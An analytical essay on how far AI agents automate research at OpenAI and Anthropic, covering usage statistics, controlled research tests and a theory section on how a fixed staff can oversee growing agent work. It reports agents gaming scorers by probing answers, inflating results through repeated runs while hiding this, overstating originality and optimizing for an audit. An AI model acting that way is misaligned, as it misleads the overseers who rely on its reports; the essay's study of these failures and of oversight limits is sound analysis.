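Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If the two totals were equal at the start of June, the ratio doubled 1.6 times in two and a half months, or about once every six and a half weeks.

Another year at that pace would give each researcher about 750 agent-workdays of help every day, the equivalent of 250 agents running round the clock. One good reason not to extrapolate is that the starting date is vague. If the agents caught up with the researchers only at the end of June, the doubling time was four weeks.

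Much of the growth came from people adopting a new tool, which they can do only once. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median token use among OpenAI's research staff rose 56-fold. It also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department, so the surge was not specific to research.

Growth may already have slowed. OpenAI published an update in November, and according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), its researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays a day in October. At the summer's pace, the average would have been nearly 8. The doubling time had apparently lengthened to about ten weeks, though the August and October figures may not be exactly comparable. August's is per workday of human labour, while October's is a daily average, which would be lower if it includes weekends.

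An agent running for 24 hours completes three agent-workdays, so the August figure is equivalent to one agent per person running around the clock. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compares this to a factory paying for a second and third shift. In practice, researchers run agents in bursts. By October, more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

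Spending has grown faster than running time. Tunguz puts the median researcher's use at $14 a day in late March, and by mid-August it was over $600. It reached $2,400 in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), while use at the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 in August to $23,000. From August to October, median spending quadrupled while average running time did not quite double. A median and an average can move differently, but an hour of agent time probably also became more expensive. OpenAI lists shifts to costlier models among the possible causes, along with changes in how the models behave and in the software that runs them. A costlier hour may well be more productive, but the dollar figures don't measure how much more.

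The monthly doubling in spending that Epoch AI reported is similarly limited because it describes only recent growth. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted separate growth rates to different periods.

### How much of the work the agents finish

OpenAI's November update also gives the share of researchers' delegated tasks that agents complete without anyone stepping in. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

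We can roughly compare these rates with METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A line through the March rates reaches 50% success at about 50 minutes, and a line through the two October rates reaches it at a little over two hours. The horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks would therefore have doubled about every five months. That growth rate is near the bottom of the range in Tadepalli's model, but it would still give a return on automation of about 2.9, compared with 0.95 from Anthropic's task ratings.

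The horizon is much shorter than on METR's tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. But this compares different companies' models, and OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody had to help. Two data points are also weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

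Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Agents have replaced people in some work, such as helping researchers fix broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for this, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked their questions instead.

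Agents have taken over much less of the planning. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November update complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

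Researchers are testing more ideas. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, even though OpenAI had paused some training in late July after a security incident. But the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

### Code, tasks and self-reported speed at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

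If a fifth of the code did not come from Claude, these two figures imply that this fifth alone is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. That is odd, because engineers now mostly direct and review. Part of the explanation is that the remaining fifth includes lines that other software generated automatically and work by Claude that Anthropic's records miss. People's share of the code is therefore below 20%, perhaps well below. But share of code doesn't measure all of people's work, since a person may spend a week choosing the right experiment and write no code.

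The eightfold increase is also a poor measure of productivity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain. Thomas Kwa imagines engineers who used to spend half their time coding, on projects that need coding and other work in fixed proportions. However fast coding became, they could at most double their code. This is Amdahl's law again, and by the same arithmetic an eightfold rise would require coding to have filled at least seven eighths of an engineer's time. More likely, engineers now write more code for each useful result, for example by testing ideas they would once have dropped. Kwa's modelling assumptions are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

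Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

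METR was harsher about another Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

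The March poll was a different survey, so these criticisms may not apply to it. But its respondents still had to imagine how much they would have produced without a tool they used every day.

Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the source of Anthropic's task ratings, relies less on such guesses and covers 378 categories of task. The Rundown AI reports that the share of work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure weights tasks by human working time, so many small code changes cannot dominate it.

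Even so, the 26% is not AI's share of the labour. It includes the time people spend directing and checking Claude, which is human labour, and it leaves out the AI labour in the other 74% of the work, where Claude often does large pieces under closer direction.

### Whether Anthropic's research is twice as fast

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2x was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

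METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, based on how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than on how the company's staff felt about their work. It tracked benchmark results with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

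The result depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gives 1.4. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

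METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's August judgement quite well. But the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so research with vaguer goals may have sped up by less.

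### Why activity grows faster than progress

Even if each person at Anthropic produced four times as much, the company would not progress four times as fast, because research also needs compute. If labour's share of the cost is a third, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and σ is 1, four times as much labour raises research output by only 59%. If labour's share is a half, output doubles. The poll and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, though this doesn't show that the poll is right.

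Some of the extra output is also worth less than the time it would have taken a person to produce. METR's (2026) survey of technical workers distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard far faster than by hand, even though it adds little to the project.

In a larger example from Anthropic's records, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that would not have happened without Claude. Counting them as four researcher-years of AI labour would imply that they were worth as much as four years of a researcher's usual work.

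The choice of tasks can bias a measurement in either direction. OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they probably overstate what agents could do across all of research. METR (2026) asked software developers to submit tasks for a study of AI's effect on productivity, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study was missing tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate of the effect was probably too low.

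Individual success stories are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions favour successes, and that those contributions are difficult to weigh against human effort. Tracking the capabilities of finished models avoids some of this bias, but a contribution shows up only after someone has trained and tested a model. Separating out AI's part also requires estimating what people and training compute contributed.

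Both of those have been growing. At OpenAI, researcher time spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff moved into safety work. A research organisation that gains people, chips and agents in the same year will produce more, but you can't tell from its total output how much each added.

### What would give a true human share

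OpenAI has asked one survey question that comes close to measuring researcher-equivalents. The question was hypothetical, and the median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, for three months of access to frontier agents. By that judgement, 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them. If human and AI labour simply add up, the agents supply 40 of the 100 units of labour and the human share is 60%. At 5.7 agent-workdays per person, each agent-workday would be worth about 0.12 of a researcher's day.

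The choice was hypothetical, but people may still have been reluctant to trade away their team. Some respondents may also have assumed that they would keep older agents if they lost the newest ones. Either would make the agents look less valuable than they are.

The table shows the human share implied by this and the other published figures. The two rows based on list prices assume that a researcher costs $2,000 a day, and the staff poll row treats a fourfold output as one unit of human labour and three of AI labour.

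| Company and measure | AI labour per unit of human labour | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, running time, mid-August | 3.1 | 24% |
| OpenAI, running time, October | 5.7 | 15% |
| OpenAI, list price, median researcher, October | 1.2 | 45% |
| OpenAI, list price, 90th percentile, October | 11.5 | 8% |
| OpenAI, headcount staff would trade | 0.67 | 60% |
| Anthropic, merged code, May | More than 4 | Under 20% |
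| Anthropic, staff poll, March | 3 | 25% |

To report the true human share of research labour, a company would have to publish how many hours its people spend on research. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including some who manage projects or provide support. It already tallies researchers' effort by area, in workweeks, but treats the tally as a proxy rather than a full count of time worked.

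The company would also have to publish a conversion rate between agent time and human time. It could draw a random sample of agent tasks, including those that researchers abandoned, and have experienced staff judge whether each was worth doing and how long a person would have taken. Better still, it could time people doing some of the sampled tasks without agents. It would have to assign these tasks at random, since METR's experience suggests that staff would otherwise hold back the ones they least wanted to do by hand.

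Suppose AI agents run for 5,700 agent-workdays a day alongside 1,000 researchers, and the sample shows that 30% of that time went into work that the company used and would have paid a person to do. If each of those 1,710 agent-workdays replaced half a day of a researcher's time, AI labour would equal 855 researchers and the human share would be 54%. If each replaced two days, the human share would be 23%, even though OpenAI's published running time would be the same.

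The company would also need to show which tasks its people spend their hours on, because the human share can't show whether people are scarce unless it is compared with the share of tasks that only people can do. In August, 74% of Anthropic's work still needed closer human involvement. If all of that work were human-only, people would be scarce at every human share in the table, but Claude already did large parts of most of it. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which would be surprising if only people could do three quarters of the research.

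## Controlled tests: what AI research still needs people for

In 2026, several research groups tested more directly which research tasks only people can do, by removing the people and seeing what went wrong. Their agents did best when people had already chosen the problem and a way to score the answers, and worst when the agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

### Problems with a fixed score

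Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so comparing them between models and with people is more informative than looking at the 52-fold figure alone.

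Anthropic's experiment on whether weak models can supervise strong ones also had a fixed score. Agents closed 97% of a performance gap, and two researchers closed 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows that the 23% is a poor guide to what people can do, because the two researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

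Besides the problem and the score, people gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

The agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and some exploited this in a way that none of the researchers had predicted. They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Tests on new data are therefore more informative, and their results were mixed. The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another strong one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect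 that they adapted the method badly.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether human direction helps AI agents do research. The agents tried to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small language models, and were scored on public benchmarks. For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers averaging 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed methods. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs did about equally well.

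The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea for every one of the seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had human ideas to work from, since all of them had read a survey of the published literature. In a single trial without the survey, they closed 21% of the gap on flattery instead of 29%.

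Chen and colleagues had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the automated audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only ten faults.

Agents mostly get these results by using known techniques well. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and found that the strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined existing methods. More time doesn't necessarily help. In four three-day runs in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agents spent most of their time on small changes that brought little or no improvement. The one big success, a 99.5% cut in error, came when an agent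 thought of using a neural network's answer as the starting point for a separate solver. The agent had this idea well into the run and didn't reach it through gradual improvement.

### When a high score requires a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose models whose training data did not include the SDPO paper, blocked their internet access and gave each one 3,000 GPU-hours. The agents had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch AI compared their gains with those from SDPO.

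OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we ignore that its method made training much slower. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although their transcripts show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them at all. Both also overstated how original their methods were. A company that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

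By the time Epoch AI finished the write-up, newer models had come out whose training data already covered SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without attribution. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

Owen and Bye take this as a sign that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. But Fable 5.1's failure also looks like poor judgement. A researcher who knew that a published method worked would probably have suspected a mistake in the code before abandoning the method.

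Agents may have done much better on the weak-to-strong problem because the standard was lower. They had to beat the results of a week spent tuning old methods, while in InnovationEval they had to match a new method that improved on an already strong one.

### Questions without a score

Research often has no test to pass, and even in ordinary programming, a good score does not guarantee a useful result. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests.

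In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its internal weights, and the other was about detecting when changes in the data have made a model for tabular data unreliable. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading AI conference.

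The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours, rejected them all, and wrote a paper claiming that no approach of that kind could work.

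The agents used AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer might therefore be able to do some of the judging, but since both papers were poor, nobody knows whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

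Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the test's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they point out. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. However, a repeat of the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, except that Sol used its whole budget in just over two days.

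Newer models may do better, but they still seem to fall short of a good employee. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of staff. Epoch AI studies AI progress and does not build leading models, so its tasks may differ from those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

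### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgement, deciding what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' early 2026 sessions with Claude, each one a point where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the first copy or the researcher had chosen better.

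The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure shows whether Claude has better judgement than a researcher. A second, equally good researcher would also tend to win where the first had gone wrong and lose where the first had chosen well. Anthropic did not publish scores for a second researcher, so we have nothing to compare the 64% with. The rise from 51% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same kind of moment.

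If these rates held for all of a researcher's decisions, the researcher would have to go wrong on over two thirds of them for Claude's choice to be better more than half the time. Claude would be more useful as a second opinion, but someone would still need judgement to decide when to take its advice.

### Whether judgement will stay human-only

Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, but doubts that this will hold AI back for long. It argues that most progress is incremental. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI may also learn judgement, as it learned to explain jokes after being bad at it.

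The company also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good judgement, because people could concentrate on the few per cent of the work that sets the direction. This seems too strong if the staff is fixed. If setting the direction is 5% of the work in every project, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20-fold. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once unless the 5% kept shrinking.

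Wen and colleagues question whether research needs good taste or just a variety of ideas. An agent that can test a hundred ideas with little compute doesn't need to know in advance which is best. Testing many ideas worked in their experiment partly because each training run took less than two hours. When a test needs a large share of a company's chips, the company can't try every idea, so choosing well becomes much more valuable.

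Iyer, however, argues in *Does AI speed up research?* that judgement is hard to train because a model can't replay the history of a field to practise choosing questions. InnovationEval suggests a partial solution: a model that has never seen a recent paper could practise by trying to match its results. But each attempt would cost thousands of dollars, and someone else would already have chosen the problem.

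Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a way to think about agents that are fast but limited. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree. After a company spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left is

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

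Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 apples and agents can reach only the 60 low ones. Every $1 million spent on people halves the number of apples left, and every $100,000 spent on agents halves the number of low apples left. The table shows how many apples would remain.

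| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 93 | 70 | 70 |
| $500,000 | 71 | 42 | 41 |
| $1 million | 50 | 40 | 29 |
| $2 million | 25 | 40 | 14 |
| $4 million | 6 | 40 | 4 |

The best plan is to spend about the first $375,000 on agents and the rest on people. At that point only about four low apples are left, and spending another dollar on agents would find no more apples than spending it on people. If it can't hire anyone, the company gains almost nothing by running more agents and has to wait for its existing staff to pick the high apples or for a new model that can reach higher.

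In this model, each generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a lasting increase in speed. Agents could sustain the acceleration without people only if each generation improved its successor more than its predecessor had improved it. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what today's agents can achieve.

A public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible is consistent with this. People contributed a new training algorithm called Muon, which cut training time by 21%. Two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty examined saved about 1% each. This evidence is from before April 2026. The researchers OpenAI interviewed in the autumn said the company's coding agent had since helped generate key insights for a new model.

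The model leaves out the help that agents give to people. It also assumes that people's harder discoveries never open up easier improvements for agents, though in practice they often do. This effect would make a small research staff more valuable, because each of its ideas would give many agents work to do.

AI seems to lag behind people in judgement rather than be permanently unable to match them. Its scores on choosing the next step are rising, and AI reviewers already notice many of the right problems. But none of the tests shows how long the lag will last. If AI labour doubles every four months, it would double six times during a two-year lag, and a fixed human staff could still limit research throughout that time.

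### An experiment that varies the number of people

These tests show that agents still do some research tasks badly, but not how large a share of research those tasks make up. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. Under the theory, whether people are scarce depends on that share.

No published test varies the number of people while holding AI labour constant. Chen and colleagues come closest by comparing runs with and without a human idea, but one written idea is very little human labour, and the agents had a fixed score to guide them afterwards.

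A better experiment could use unpublished research questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Every team would get the same agents and computing power, and the organisers would randomly assign each team one, two or four researchers. After three months, experts who did not know the team sizes would count how many questions each team had answered well. Several experts would have to grade each answer, because reviewers often disagree. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

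The capacity formula predicts how much more research a team would do with two researchers instead of one, if σ is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 3.1 units of AI labour per team | 99.2 units of AI labour per team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% more | 92% more |
| 90% | 24% more | 23% more |
| 99% | 24% more | 1% more |

With 3.1 units of AI labour, the experiment couldn't show whether AI can do 90% or 99% of the tasks. With 99.2 units, the figures would be 23% and 1%, a difference that a large enough experiment could detect. The teams would therefore need far more agents per person than companies use today, and enough computing power to keep them all running.

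The organisers could also vary what people do. In some teams, people would only set the direction at the start. In others, they would only review results each week and could make the agents start again. If weekly reviews helped much more than initial directions, people would be needed more for judging results than for setting direction. The organisers would have to repeat the tests with new questions every few months, because newer models may be more capable and may already have seen the answers to the old ones.

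Testing how well people and agents choose research questions would take longer, because it may be years before other researchers find out whether an answer was useful.

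## Oversight in theory: how much AI work a fixed staff can check

Even if agents could choose and interpret their own experiments, a company might still want people to check the agents' work. If there are too few people to do this, either research slows down while work waits for their approval, or it goes ahead with less checking.

Either situation could count as an oversight bottleneck, but managers will notice it sooner if approval is compulsory, because finished work piles up. If approval is optional, work continues without review, and the company may discover the errors months later or never. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Compulsory approval can keep this gap closed by making research wait, whereas optional approval lets it grow.

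### Minutes of checking per hour of agent work

Suppose a company has a staff of 1,000 who spend half of each eight-hour day checking AI work, which gives 4,000 hours of checking a day. If the company had OpenAI's August 2026 ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to every human workday, its agents would run for 24,800 hours a day. The staff would have 9.7 minutes to check each hour of agent work. After five doublings of AI labour, which would cut the human share from 24% to 1%, they would have 18 seconds.

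More generally, let H be the hours available for checking each day and X the number of agent-hours. If people check a fraction *f* of the work and spend *t* hours on each agent-hour they check, they can keep up only if

*f* · *t* · X ≤ H

With H fixed, *f* · *t* has to halve each time X doubles. The company can halve the share of the work it checks, halve the time it spends on each check, or reduce both by less.

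| Doublings of AI labour | Agent-hours a day | Time per agent-hour if people check everything | Share people can check at 30 minutes per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,800 | 9.7 minutes | 32% |
| 1 | 49,600 | 4.8 minutes | 16% |
| 3 | 198,400 | 1.2 minutes | 4% |
| 5 | 793,600 | 18 seconds | 1% |

Agent-hours are a crude measure of how much there is to check, because reviewers read an agent's output rather than watch it work. Six hours spent on a dead end might produce one sentence to check. But even if the actual checking work is only a quarter of what the table assumes, the staff reach the same point just two doublings later.

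Most remedies also postpone overload by only a few doublings of AI labour. If the staff checked AI work all day and did no research, they would postpone it by one doubling. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) analyses the same problem for patent offices, courts and academic journals, which become overloaded when the number of submissions times the review time for each exceeds the reviewers' capacity. If that load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. At a company whose AI labour doubles every four months, those two measures would postpone overload by 4 months and about 17 months.

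Naito's condition is a hypothesis without supporting data, and it concerns institutions that outsiders can flood with submissions. An AI company decides how many agents to run, so it can always stay within its reviewers' capacity by running fewer, but it would get much less work done. At half an hour of review per agent-hour, 1,000 people could approve 8,000 agent-hours a day, less than a third of what the agents in the example already do. Running more agents than they could review would only add to the backlog.

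If the company instead uses the work without approval, the number of errors that get through grows faster than the amount of work. Suppose one agent-hour in 100 contains a serious error, and people find every error in the work they check. At the start, agents make 248 serious errors a day, of which 168 get through. After five doublings, they make 7,936 a day, of which 7,856 get through. The work has grown 32-fold, and the errors that get through have grown 47-fold. To keep those errors at 168 a day, the agents would have to make a serious error only once in about 4,700 hours.

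### Delays begin before capacity runs out

Compulsory approval causes delays well before reviewers are fully occupied, because work arrives irregularly and some reviews take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory to people who review AI drafts. The average wait before a review begins is proportional to

ρ/(1−ρ)

where ρ is the reviewers' workload as a fraction of their capacity. For a single reviewer, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the wait is 4 review times when ρ is 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If a review takes half an hour, these waits are two hours, a little over one working day and a little over six.

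Steady doubling makes the onset abrupt. Suppose a reviewer is busy half the time and the workload doubles every four months. The average wait starts at one review time, passes 4 in under three months and reaches 19 about a week before the four months are up. From then on, the queue grows without limit. (The formula describes a queue that has had time to settle, so actual delays would lag somewhat behind.)

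Reviewers can shorten the wait by sharing a queue. If ten reviewers share one and work at 95% of capacity, the average wait is only about 1.7 times the average review time. But all ten must understand the work well enough to judge it, which is difficult in specialised research.

Bartolucci and Vivo also count the time people spend repairing errors that reviewers missed. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft of it takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes over two hours to fix. Although the AI draft takes no human time to produce, the average task still takes 0.85 hours of it. A fixed staff could therefore handle only 18% more tasks than it could by hand. If the staff had been busy less than 76% of the time, tasks would wait longer than before, because an occasional long repair delays every task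 behind it.

A busy reviewer also has good reason to check less. In the model, reviewers examine a draft only if its estimated chance of containing an error is above a threshold, which rises with the harm from delaying other work. In another example, drafts become more likely to contain errors on average, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. Reviewers would then approve, without examining it, a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong that they would have examined before. Checking can become optional in this way without anyone changing the rule that a reviewer must click "approve".

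*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When work exceeds that load, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. With a fixed staff, only the first two are possible, so the rule would protect the quality of checking by limiting the speed of research.

### What a random sample can find

A company that can't check all of its agents' work can still estimate their error rate from a random sample. Suppose its staff check 1,000 agent-hours a day, spending half an hour on each, which takes an eighth of their checking time. If 20 of those agent-hours contain an error, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. This estimate is about equally precise whether the agents ran for 24,800 hours or 793,600, because its precision depends almost entirely on the number of hours checked.

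But a sample is poor at catching one particular error, such as a single agent deleting the records of an experiment. The chance of catching it is the fraction of work sampled, which falls from 4% to 0.13% over five doublings. A clean sample also becomes less reassuring. If people find no serious errors in 1,000 agent-hours, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows for as many as 74 serious errors a day at the start, and almost 2,400 after five doublings.

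Random checks therefore work best on mistakes that agents repeat. Copies of one model often have the same weaknesses, and a fault that affects one agent-hour in 100 will appear about ten times in the sample. For rare and irreversible actions, the staff need some way to target their checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping human review for actions that are novel, irreversible or high-impact.

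Sorting work by risk could help the staff find many more serious errors. After five doublings, they can check 1% of the work if they spend half an hour on each agent-hour. If they chose that work at random, they would find 1% of the serious errors. If 90% of those errors were in the 1% of work that the company rated riskiest, they could find 90%. But after one more doubling they could check only half of the riskiest 1%, so the sorting would have to keep getting more accurate for them to find the same share of errors.

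### Supervising by exception

Another way to save time is for supervisors to deal only with the cases that agents refer to them. Economists have long studied human organisations of this kind. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows why a company might have production workers handle the common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists. If each worker refers *e* cases an hour and each case takes *h* hours of a supervisor's time, one supervisor can support

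1/(*e* · *h*)

workers. Economists call this number the supervisor's *span of control*. Halving the rate of referrals doubles it.

Suppose agents' tasks run for six hours, and half of them need one 15-minute intervention. Each agent then refers a case every 12 hours on average, so one supervisor can support 48 agents. The staff's 4,000 hours a day would cover 192,000 agent-hours, nearly three doublings above the starting level. After that, either the rate of referrals or the time per case would have to halve with each further doubling, much as in the capacity calculation.

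The arrangement depends on agents recognising when they need help. The workers in Garicano's model pass on problems they can't solve, but an agent may hand over a misleading result without any sign of trouble, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Referrals could fall because agents have become more capable or because they have become overconfident, and a supervisor who sees only the referrals can't tell which. The company would still have to check a sample of the work that agents didn't refer.

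### Judgement as the fixed input

Thinner supervision may not matter much if all it does is make each project slightly less productive. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, has a model of this kind, though its purpose is to predict the size of research teams. A laboratory has a leader with judgement C and one unit of attention, which the leader divides among projects in proportion to their size. The laboratory's output is

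C^(1−β) · X^β

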